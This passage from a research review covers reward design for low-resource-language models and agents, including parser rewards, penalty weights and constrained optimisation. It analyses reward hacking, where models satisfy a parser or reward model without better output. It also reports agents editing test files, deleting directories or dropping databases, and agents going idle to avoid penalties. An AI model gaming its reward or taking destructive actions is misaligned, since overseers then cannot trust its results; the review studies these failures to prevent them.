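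It is less clear that the speakers were responding to grammar. On a five-point scale, the Icelandic raters gave the trained model 0.51 points more for fluency but only 0.01 more for grammar. The Danish raters gave it 0.70 more for grammar, although the Danish parser often misses agreement errors and mainly checks that a clause is complete. If the parser's verdicts on case and agreement had caused the preference, the grammar ratings should have risen most in Icelandic.

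Word variety may explain the Icelandic result. It rose from 0.840 to 0.912 in Icelandic but barely changed in Danish, and one of the published Icelandic examples shows the base model repeating a root within a word. The researchers did not report an Icelandic model trained without the variety term, so it is unclear how much of the 80% is due to the parser.

The Norwegian speakers showed no significant preference. They judged a different model, NorMistral-7B, so their verdict does not apply directly to the model whose parser scores appear above. In a separate study, raters had already given the base version of NorMistral-7B 4.7 out of 5 for grammar, which left little for a parser to correct.

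Language models are an unreliable substitute for these speakers. On 25 other Icelandic pairs, Anthropic's Fable-5 preferred the trained model 19 times and the base model four times, or 83% for the trained model excluding ties. On the same pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model 13 times and the base model 11 times, or 54%. A developer who used only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. Like the native speakers, Fable-5 rated the trained model much higher than the base model for fluency and almost the same for grammar.

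Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that existing linguistic resources can substitute for human judgements. Their results show that a parser can improve a model when no preference labels are available. But they trained no model on human preferences, so the study cannot show whether a parser works as well as human labels, or how many labels would produce the same gain. Training on a few hundred human comparisons of Icelandic text might have produced a larger gain or no gain at all.

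### Reward hacking in Icelandic

A model can learn to satisfy the parser without writing better sentences, which is a form of reward hacking. To look for this, the researchers compared SAGA with three other ways of training the same Icelandic model. Two of these, GRPO and a variant of DPO that weights each pair by its score, are online methods, so the model writes new continuations throughout training and Greynir scores them at every step. The third, ordinary DPO, used a fixed set of correct and deliberately corrupted sentences. The table also includes two less successful versions of SAGA, one of which adds a penalty that stops the preferred continuations from becoming less likely than they were in the base model.

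| Training method | Training parser | Independent parser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| DPO on corrupted sentences | 59.7% | 76.5% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Online DPO weighted by score | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, one round | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, one round, with the extra penalty | 85.1% | 75.3% |
| SAGA, two rounds | 85.4% | 72.0% |

The researchers count an Icelandic model as reward hacking if its score rises on the training parser and falls below the base model's on the independent one. Both online methods meet this definition, but GRPO does so by only one point, or four of 400 continuations. The last two rows also meet it, although the paper does not mark them as reward hacking. These results therefore show only that one version of SAGA avoided the problem for one round.

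There is still good reason to expect more reward hacking with online methods. If the model writes something that fools the parser, an online method rewards it immediately, and the model produces more of it in the next step. SAGA scores a fixed batch written before the round began, so a trick has to be common in that batch before training can reinforce it. A second round uses a new batch from the changed model, which gives the trick another chance to spread.

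The Danish comparison is somewhat more convincing. GRPO raised success on the training parser from 80.0% to 88.5% but left the independent parser's score unchanged at 86.5%. SAGA reached 100% on the training parser and 99.5% on the independent one. However, this compares four rounds of SAGA with a single GRPO training run.

Large gains on the training parser are also a reason to suspect reward hacking. When the researchers repeated the first round with three other model families, the largest gain in any language came from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, whose success rate in Icelandic rose from 55.0% to 86.6%. That run was the only one of the repeats that they flagged for reward hacking.

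SAGA's clearest advantage over the online methods is that it takes less computing time. In a test with a smaller Icelandic model, the researchers estimated that it needed 0.19 hours on one graphics processor, while GRPO and online DPO took 4.8 hours. A parser can score the whole batch on ordinary processors without holding up training.

### Why yes-or-no verdicts failed

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time for Danish. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts 500 real Wikipedia sentences, so lower is better. The last column subtracts the independent parser's average quality score from the share of continuations that the training parser accepts. The researchers treat a difference above 0.20 as a sign of reward hacking.

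| Danish version | Training parser | Perplexity | Difference between parsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, four rounds | 99.5% | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| No word-variety term | 98.5% | 32.5 | 0.22 |
| Yes-or-no parser verdicts | 69.0% | 54.3 | 0.29 |
| No constant reward for a valid parse | 77.0% | 12.2 | 0.27 |
| No minimum score difference | 95.5% | 32.7 | 0.09 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, the model's final success rate on the training parser was 69.0%, the same as the base model's, and its word variety fell from about 0.90 to 0.66. This is probably because a yes-or-no verdict cannot separate two continuations that both parse. A dull, repetitive sentence is then as likely to be preferred as a natural one, and training makes such sentences more common. With graded scores, the parser still determines which continuations fail, but the quality and variety terms determine which of the others is preferred.

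The variety term seems to prevent some of this repetition. Removing it hardly affected parse success on the training parser, which was 98.5%, but made the model worse at predicting real text. In a separate run with the parser score alone, parse success fell to 61.0%, below the untrained model, and word variety fell to 0.831. The size of the effect is uncertain because parse success differed so much between the two runs, but the researchers flagged both for reward hacking.

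Even the full method improves only what its score measures. The Icelandic model's exact-match score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 24.5 to 14.3, and its F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 46.6 to 38.6. The reward formula does not favour true sentences over false ones. Some of the loss may also come from training on sentence fragments at all, regardless of the parser's verdicts. The researchers tested only the base model and the SAGA model on this task, so they could not separate the two causes. For answering questions in Icelandic, a developer might be better off with the base model, despite its grammatical errors.

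A parser-trained model can help with a closely related language. Swedish training that started from the Danish model reached a perplexity of 29.7, compared with 41.7 when starting afresh, and parse success was about the same (97.0% compared with 97.5%). This still required a Swedish parser.

### Testing rules against random rewards in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, included a control that the Icelandic reading test lacked, a model trained for the same number of steps on random rewards. They had fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen model to reason in Greek before answering. It did so on 98% of Greek questions, but 24.1% of its answers lacked the final answer line that the prompt required. In 3.5% of cases it put the answer in its reasoning instead. When users asked it in Greek to reason in English, it complied less than half the time.

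The researchers checked for these faults with code. Three checks rewarded a correct number, including the answer line, and finishing within the length limit. A fourth rewarded reasoning in the language of the question, or in another language if the user had asked for one, and a fifth gave extra reward for following such requests. The researchers trained with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, sampling eight answers to each. They set the thresholds for success before training began.

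| Training reward | Answer line missing | Answer in the reasoning | Obeys request for English reasoning | Greek reasoning on Greek questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 97.98% |
| Random | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 98.06% |
| Correctness, answer line and length | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 98.22% |
| Same, plus language | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 98.02% |
| Same, plus language and obedience | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 98.27% |

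Random rewards changed almost nothing, so the improvements in format must come from the rules. This control matters because random rewards alone had raised another Qwen model's mathematics score. Each row comes from one run, but all three runs with real rewards used the same first three checks, so they roughly repeat the main result. The changes in the request column are less certain. Obedience rose by 9.1 points when it had its own reward, less than the 15 points the researchers had required before calling it trainable.

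The language rule appears to have been unnecessary. Without it, the model still reasoned in Greek on 98.2% of Greek questions, because the earlier fine-tuning had taught it to. The rule may even have made the model slightly less likely to switch language on request.

None of this needed preference labels, but it did need questions with known numerical answers, which the researchers took from public datasets. Those answers provided a positive signal, which penalties alone lack. Even so, accuracy rose by only about 3.5 points, well under the 7.7-point difference between earlier fine-tuning runs that varied only in random seed.

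The code checks also took work to get right. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote 28 attacks on their own reward, three of which succeeded. In one, fluent Greek text containing no calculation earned full marks, so they required the reasoning to include an intermediate value. The number checker also had to follow Greek conventions, in which 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, so a developer who reuses an English checker could easily penalize correct Greek answers.

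### Script checks outside Europe

Work on languages outside Europe has mostly used simpler rules, such as whether an answer is in the right script. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) give the same formula for training in Indian languages:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}}.$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the share of the prompt's instructions that the answer follows, $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the share of its words in the right script, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ is a penalty for repetition. Suppose a user gives four instructions in Hindi. An English answer that follows all four scores 1.0, while a Hindi answer that follows three scores 1.05. A Hindi answer that follows only two scores 0.8, less than the English one. The weight of 0.3 on $R_{\text{lang}}$ sets what share of the instructions the model can miss and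 still score higher by answering in the right script.

A script check has high coverage and takes almost no compute, but it tests very little. Hindi and Marathi share a script, so the program also needs a tool that identifies the language. When the target language is unknown, the program skips the language reward. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* notes that an answer in the right script can still be wrong. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines two training runs from the same starting model, one of them with added rewards for Indian languages. It reports that both runs led to losses as well as gains, as happened with the Icelandic model.

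Some developers give the check more influence over the reward. *Think Natively* (2025) subtracts a full point if either the reasoning or the answer contains any language other than the user's. The rewards for the Arabic model in *Jais 3* (2026) combine penalties with caps. An answer substantially in the wrong script can score at most 0, and one that is severely repetitive can score at most −0.5, however many instructions it follows. The caps prevent a model from making up for a serious fault by doing well elsewhere, which an ordinary penalty allows.

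Rewarding the meaning of an answer usually requires a reference to compare it with. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), a Tibetan–Chinese translation model first learned from 5,000 translated sentence pairs, then trained on about 90,000 more samples with a reward for similarity of meaning. Its similarity score rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which counts matching phrases and was not the reward, rose less, from 0.40 to 0.45. Both scores are compared with those from before the model trained on the extra samples, so some of the gain may come from the added data rather than the reward.

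### Borrowing preferences from larger languages

Instead of writing rules, a developer can apply a reward model trained on English preferences to another language. This works only if the underlying network handles that language well enough to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested this approach on four Indian languages by translating English preference data and correcting the translations by hand.

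One of their prompts asks how to hotwire a car. In English and Hindi, the reward model scored the safe reply higher than the unsafe one. In Bodo, it gave the unsafe reply −2.45 and the safe one −3.64, so training on these scores would have made a model more likely to explain how to steal a car. The table shows how often the same reward model picked the better reply in a safety dataset, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

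| Language | Reward model alone | With retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 77.7% |

Ghosal and colleagues obtained the second column by adding examples to the reward model's prompt. A search model finds these examples, which are good and bad replies to similar questions in larger Indian languages such as Hindi and Bengali. If the errors are random, this raises the value of one Bodo verdict from less than 0.01 of a trusted label to about 0.08, by the exchange rate for weak labels. But the method still needs labels, because the search model is trained on replies in the small language that somebody has marked as good or bad. The researchers also did not train a language model on the improved scores, so it is unknown whether the scores are accurate enough to be useful.

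Borrowed preferences work better in European languages. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a reward model built on a multilingual base model but trained only on English preference data. It picked the better reply 88% of the time on a benchmark covering 23 languages. They had a model write 64 answers to each prompt, selected pairs by the same rule as SAGA, and trained with DPO.

On language and knowledge tests in seven languages, EuroLLM-9B, the larger of the two models, improved in 10 of 14 comparisons and never lost more than 1.3 points. Most gains were around one point or less. Changes for the smaller model, aya-3B, were close to zero. The paper's text reports that aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 comparisons, but its table shows seven improvements.

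The gains were larger on open-ended questions, where language models judged the answers. The trained EuroLLM-9B beat its untrained version in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, as well as in all seven larger languages. No people judged the answers, and the results again depended on which model judged them. One judge gave the trained aya-3B a win rate of 61% in Danish, while another gave it 49%.

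Danish is the only language both studies trained on, but their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues trained on coding, reasoning and chat, and their Danish scores on general tests rose by about one point. SAGA greatly improved its Danish model's grammar, but the effect on the model's general ability in Danish is unknown. A reward model covers more of what people want from an answer, while a parser can detect errors that a reward model trained on English may miss. A developer could use both, with the parser's score as a penalty, but neither study tried this.

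The two studies agree more closely on the risk of online training. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to score new Danish answers throughout training, the trained model stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. Training on a fixed batch gained about 0.6 points. They attribute the weaker online result to the model exploiting the reward model's biases, but they tested only one language, with fewer answers per prompt, and call the result suggestive.

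A borrowed reward model may also favour unnatural text, because it has seen little good writing in the language. *CM-Align* (2025) argues that applying rewards across languages produces low-quality preference data for similar reasons. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) partly addressed the problem for Norwegian by training a fluent model on its own answers, so that even a poor judge could only choose among fluent ones. Native speakers rated the resulting model more fluent than models fine-tuned on machine translations or on several languages at once.

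For the smallest languages, a developer may have neither a parser nor a reward model that works in the language. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) instead trains a model to make better use of reference material in its prompt, for languages such as Kalamang, which has a published grammar book but very little other text. Turning a grammar book into a checker would be much harder, since its rules are written for human readers. The paper cites earlier evidence that models learn little from a book's explanations of grammar and rely mostly on its translated example sentences.

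## Agents: penalising forbidden actions when trials are few

Li and Shi designed RLVP for phone agents, which have few trials to learn from, while small languages lack annotators. Many of the rules for the agents' calls have no bearing on whether a call succeeds. An agent that phones outside business hours, or keeps ringing a person who has asked it to stop, may settle more disputes than one that follows the rules. Training on results alone would reward agents for breaking the rules.

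Li works at Pine AI, which deploys agents of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the method. All the experiments used stand-ins for live calls, including simulated office tasks, shell commands, theorem proving and software repair. Li and Shi expect the mechanism, but not the exact numbers, to carry over to real calls. A coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.

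### Separate rewards for the result and for each action

RLVP keeps an ordinary reward for completing the task and adds a score from a rule engine. The engine subtracts λ for an action that breaks a rule, such as overwriting a file the agent has not read, and adds β for one that fulfils a duty, such as reading the file first. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) The training program normalises the task reward and the engine's score separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

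The argument for the extra score is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts. Let $O$ be an attempt's reward for the outcome, $P$ the sum of its credits and penalties, and $R = O + P$. In the simplest version of GRPO, an attempt's advantage on $R$ is its advantage on $O$ plus its advantage on $P$. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group $G$ gives

$$\text{Var}_G(R) = \text{Var}_G(O) + \text{Var}_G(P) + 2\,\text{Cov}_G(O,P).$$

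Li and Shi write $P$ as $\beta\Phi$, which puts $\beta^2$ in front of the second term and $\beta$ in the third. The left-hand side is the average squared advantage, so when it is zero the group provides no learning signal. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, $O$ is constant, so the first and third terms are zero and only the variance of the credits and penalties remains.

The table applies this to four failed attempts to fix a bug, with invented values of λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

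| What the agent did | Outcome reward | Advantage, outcome only | Credits and penalties | Advantage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.875 |
| Deleted a directory | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.625 |
| Edited the test file | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.625 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.375 |

With both kinds of reward, the agent learns to run the tests and to leave the directory and the test file alone. But the idle attempt also has a positive advantage. RLVP reduces this problem by attaching each penalty to the offending action rather than to the whole attempt.

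Li and Shi also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on real software bugs, almost all of which were too hard for it. When trained on outcomes alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With credits and penalties, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the model almost stopped repeating failed commands, but it still solved essentially none of the bugs. Part of the increase in productive actions was automatic, because the engine gave credit for editing files and running tests.

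### Fewer destructive commands

The most realistic test of the penalties used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent runs shell commands on a working computer. The engine penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a directory or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, five times with each kind of reward.

| | Outcome reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
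| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The drop in violations is more than eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Violations also fell from about one per productive action to one per 20, so the agent did not avoid them by doing less. However, the violation count apparently comes from the same kind of check that the engine used in training, so it would miss any damage that the rules do not cover.

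The difference in completed tasks is 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, which is not statistically significant. But success was so rare that the penalty might have halved the success rate without the experiment detecting it. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a more capable model. In their simulated office tasks, where the success rate was high, the penalties brought violations close to zero without reducing success, but Li and Shi designed those tasks themselves.

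Fewer violations do not mean that the agent needs fewer trials, and the evidence on trials comes mostly from credits. On a series of file tasks, 65% of updates with the outcome reward alone were wasted on groups in which every attempt failed and nothing distinguished them. Adding credits and penalties cut this share to 8%, and removing the credits raised it again. On theorem proving with a 4-billion-parameter model, a credit for each step towards a proof reduced the training needed to reach 90% success from 7.0 iterations to 4.4. These gains depend on the model sometimes making partial progress. In another software-repair test, none of the 156 attempts passed any of the hidden tests, so a credit for passing some of them would have had no effect.

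### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

An agent that does nothing avoids every penalty, just as an empty reply breaks no rules. Li and Shi tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on theorem proving, where its only reward signal was a penalty for each proof step that ended in an error. Success collapsed to about zero on all three seeds. Three other rewards without penalties kept the model working on every seed. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success.

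This shows that a penalty can fail badly on its own, but this penalty was unusually harsh. A model that is still learning to write proofs can hardly avoid errors, whereas an agent can easily avoid dropping a database. None of the five rewards, as the paper describes them, combined this penalty with an ordinary outcome reward, so the experiment does not show that an outcome reward would have prevented the collapse.

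A short calculation suggests that it might not have. Suppose that completing the task earns 1, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and each attempt involves $m$ penalties on average. Trying is better than doing nothing only if

$$p > m\lambda.$$

With a 5% success rate and two penalties per attempt, λ must stay below 0.025. The danger is greatest early in training, when success is rare and the agent has not yet learned to avoid violations.

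### Four rules for designing penalties

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that code can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action already, and that it cannot cheat the check.

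The theorem-proving experiment is the evidence for the second rule. A simulated airline help desk shows that the choice of which actions to penalise matters. Under general rules such as "confirm before calling", the agent stopped acting within a few training iterations, because an agent that never makes a risky call also complies. Rules based on the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. But they did no better than the outcome reward alone, because the hard part was working out which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

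Li and Shi tested the third and fourth rules on their office tasks by removing parts of the full method. Without the credits, learning was slower and less stable. The penalties reliably produced a successful and compliant agent only when Li and Shi also added credits and a few scripted demonstrations, and phased the penalties out once the agent complied.

The demonstrations matter because a credit has no effect until the agent earns it. In one task, the computer silently ignored changes to a file unless the agent had first read an access list and requested permission. The agent never did this, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method that relied only on rewards scored zero. After a single scripted demonstration, the agent solved all held-out versions of the task. When trials are scarce, a demonstration may therefore help more than any adjustment to the penalty.

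The warning about cheating comes partly from a test in which the model judged its own compliance. With the rule engine, violations fell to 0.38 per attempt. With the model as its own critic, they stayed at 0.94 and it never completed the task. (The success rate of 0.33 with the rule engine, averaged over three runs, probably means that one run succeeded and two failed.)

Li and Shi blame the critic's false-positive rate of about 6%, but this figure seems to be the share of its flags that were wrong. If the critic judged whole attempts and about 94% of them contained a violation, a critic that flagged every attempt would have the same share of wrong flags and miss no violations. Such a critic cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so its $J$ would be zero.

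### How large a penalty must be

A penalty also has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a violation raises the task reward by $g$. Because the checker misses some violations and flags some clean actions, keeping the rule is the better choice only if

$$\lambda(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) > g.$$

For example, if $g = 0.4$ and the checker catches half of all violations and flags 10% of clean actions, the condition becomes $0.4\lambda > 0.4$, so λ must exceed 1. With λ = 0.8, a violation has an average net reward of 0 and a clean action −0.08, so the agent still learns to break the rule. With λ = 1.5, the average net rewards are −0.35 for a violation and −0.15 for a clean action. When training includes a KL penalty, a λ just above the threshold makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them.

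False alarms also put an upper limit on λ. If the checker inspects $n$ actions in a task, even a fully compliant agent loses $n\lambda \cdot \text{FPR}$ on average. This loss must be less than the success rate $p$, or the agent does better by not attempting the task. With a 50% success rate and four actions, λ must be below 1.25, but it must also be above 1 to deter violations. With five actions the upper limit falls to 1, so no penalty both deters violations and makes the task worth attempting. The developer then needs a better checker, or credits that make correct actions worthwhile.

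The λ in these formulas is the penalty that the agent faces after any normalisation, which may differ from the number the developer chose. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed this problem for the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation. If the program adds the rewards and penalties before dividing, changing one weight also changes the influence of all the others. They recommend normalising each reward and penalty separately before adding them. This avoids that side effect, but the size of a penalty then depends on how common the violation is. The normalised penalty for each violation is 1 times the weight when eight of 16 attempts break a rule, and 3.9 times the weight when only one does.

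### How a floor at zero cancels penalties

A minimum on the total reward can make a penalty smaller than it looks. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on a single competition mathematics problem. A correct answer earned 1, a particular near miss earned 0.6, and other attempts earned partial credit for up to five steps of the solution. The program then subtracted 0.3 if the model went round in circles without reaching the answer and 0.5 if it did not put a final answer in the required format:

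$$r = \max(0,\; r_{\text{base}} - 0.3\,v_{\text{loop}} - 0.5\,v_{\text{format}}).$$

Each $v$ is 1 if the attempt has the corresponding fault and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens to attempts with one or both faults.

| Steps completed | Partial credit | Looping only | Both faults, no floor | Both faults, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| First two | 0.10 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
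| First four | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0 |
| All five | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |

Because the reward has a floor of zero, penalties can remove only the partial credit an attempt has earned. An attempt with no partial credit loses nothing for looping. If an attempt completes two steps and then loops, the looping penalty removes all its credit, so leaving out the answer doesn't lower its reward further. When every attempt both loops and leaves out the answer, they all get the same reward, whether they completed no steps or all five. The floor therefore weakens penalties most in groups where every attempt fails, which is where RLVP depends on them.

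The floor also has an advantage, because no attempt can score less than doing nothing. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, the model's success rate on the problem rose from 3.9% to 92.2% with this reward, compared with 10.2% when only a correct answer was rewarded. They did not report a version without the floor, so the floor's effect is unknown. A floor of −1 would have kept all the penalties in the table distinct while still limiting how much an attempt could lose.

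### Weights that adjust during training

Instead of guessing λ, a developer can decide how many violations to tolerate and have the training program find the weight, as in posterior regularisation. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to chatbots. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and maximised average reward while trying to keep average cost below a limit. After each update, the program changes the weight on the cost by

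$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. With λ = 1, $\alpha = 0.01$ and an excess of 2, the next weight is 1.02. It keeps rising until the model is within the limit, then falls.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjusted weight. However, GPT-4 judged the results, and the researchers tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5. The method also has its own settings, and between rounds of training they changed the cost limit, the starting weight and the speed of adjustment.

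Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for returning to a fixed weight, because adjusting it can make training unstable. Their penalty applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0).$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, breaking the limit can never gain more than $R_{\max}$, so a weight λ of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the excess cost of the best policy below $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ has to be at least 50. Their theorem gives the same minimum for rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, but the possible gain is then twice as large, so λ should also be twice as large. In practice they used a moderate weight without calculating this minimum. The limit applies only to the average, so a few very harmful replies could go unpenalised among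 many harmless ones.

Girgis and colleagues provide the closest comparison to rule penalties, because their adjusted weights apply to yes-or-no violations that code can check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan routes for a simulated car. The car had to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. A scene's overall score is zero if the car breaks any of these rules or ignores a traffic light.

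| Training | Overall score | Stayed on drivable area | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights chosen from earlier behaviour | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Adjusted weights, combined before normalising | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Adjusted weights, normalised separately | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

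With fixed weights, the car made more progress but left the drivable area more often than before training. The adjusted weights improved compliance but reduced progress somewhat, and the car still missed the 99% target for staying on the drivable area. The researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a better set might have come closer to the adjusted weights' results.

Adjusting the weight does not itself require preference labels. Girgis and colleagues used none, nor did Li and Shi with their fixed penalties, because code or the task supplied every reward. Dai and colleagues needed separate sets of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as safety labels. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends their method to images and uses the same kinds of annotation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also builds on their method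 but aims for a limit that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

Pandit and colleagues still needed preference pairs for helpfulness, but trained their cost model on replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that comparisons can mislead a cost model, because a harmless reply looks dangerous when annotators rank it below an even safer one. But Dai and colleagues had found that a safety classifier alone reduced harm much less than combining labels and comparisons. Pandit and colleagues changed both the data and the penalty, so their better results do not show which kind of label works best.

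When an agent has few trials, the main difficulty with an adjusted weight is measuring the violation rate. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent makes 50 calls. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of calls has a 61% chance of showing no violations, and one that breaks it in 5% has an 8% chance. The program would often lower the weight when it should raise it. A fixed penalty avoids this problem, but the developer has to estimate $g$ and the checker's error rates before the first call.

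## Experiments that vary the rules

A penalty, whatever its weight, can only discourage faults that a rule describes. Researchers have tested how much the rules matter by adding rules during training, leaving some out, changing their weights and replacing the checkers that apply them.

### Adding penalties as faults appear

Baldo and colleagues began training with no rules and added them as faults appeared. Their method, Dynalize, trains a policy on a preference-based reward model and looks for faults that the reward model encourages. Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies, two to each of 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores and whether each reply had a positive or negative advantage. This information lets it concentrate on faults in the replies that training reinforces. It then describes a fault in one or two sentences that a checker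 can apply to a single reply.

The program keeps a proposed penalty only if GLM 5.2 found the fault in replies to at least two prompts. A language model then compares the proposal with the existing penalties and discards it if they already cover the fault. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every reply against the whole list, and the program subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies. The program retires a penalty once it no longer applies to any sampled reply. The fault can return, however. A penalty for overly long stories entered the list at step 25 and again at step 45.

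The table compares this method with training on the reward model alone. Language models scored the replies from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| | Counselling, no penalties | Counselling, penalties | Stories, no penalties | Stories, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
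| Reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the policy earned higher reward-model scores but wrote worse replies, the usual sign of reward hacking. With penalties, the benchmark scores also ended slightly below their peak, though some of that drop may be noise, because picking the highest score from many checkpoints favors those that scored well by chance.

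The clearest evidence of what happens when a rule is missing is the increase in counselling replies that began with "Okay". Without penalties, their share grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered this opening. That was probably the penalty for conversational filler, which was added at step 47, after the policy had written about 24,000 replies. Five earlier penalties for other faults had not stopped the increase.

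Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. To its original set of about 30,000 pairs, they added about 15,000 more, each containing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and one that triggered at least one penalty. When they trained a new policy on the corrected reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults they found were different from the earlier ones. A fixed list of penalties might fail in the same way, but the researchers did not compare Dynalize with one. Using all 20 counselling penalties from the start would show whether changing the list during training matters.

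The improvement was also narrower than the overall scores suggest, because the penalties removed mannerisms more than they improved the counselling. Near the end of training, the average score on the part of the counselling benchmark that covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without. For clinical accuracy, the scores were 3.73 and 3.54. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so its judgements could have favoured its own penalties. Two other models judged the same conversations and found differences at least as large, but no human judges were used.

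The check for duplicates was imperfect. At least four of the 20 counselling penalties concern explaining why a technique works, so a single explanation could lower a reply's reward by more than the intended 0.5.

### Training on some instructions and testing on others

Missing rules would matter less if learning to follow some rules also made a model better at following others. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this with instructions that code can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. They trained models with GRPO on 29 new kinds of instruction and the 25 kinds in IFEval, a standard benchmark. They then tested the models on IFBench, a new benchmark with 58 other kinds.

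The last column of the table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answers to users' questions. The starting model had already gone through preference training.

| Training | Familiar kinds (IFEval) | Unseen kinds (IFBench) | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Code checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Code checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on code checks improved the score on unseen instructions by 19 points, although the model still failed more than half of them. Accuracy rose from 7% to 48% on unseen instructions about word choice, but only from 45% to 53% on those about counting.

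This transfer is a favourable case for rules, because the prompt states each instruction. A model that has practised reading instructions carefully can apply the same skill to new ones. The prompt usually doesn't mention a penalty for flattery, so learning to avoid flattery need not help the model avoid other faults, such as false claims about what it has done.

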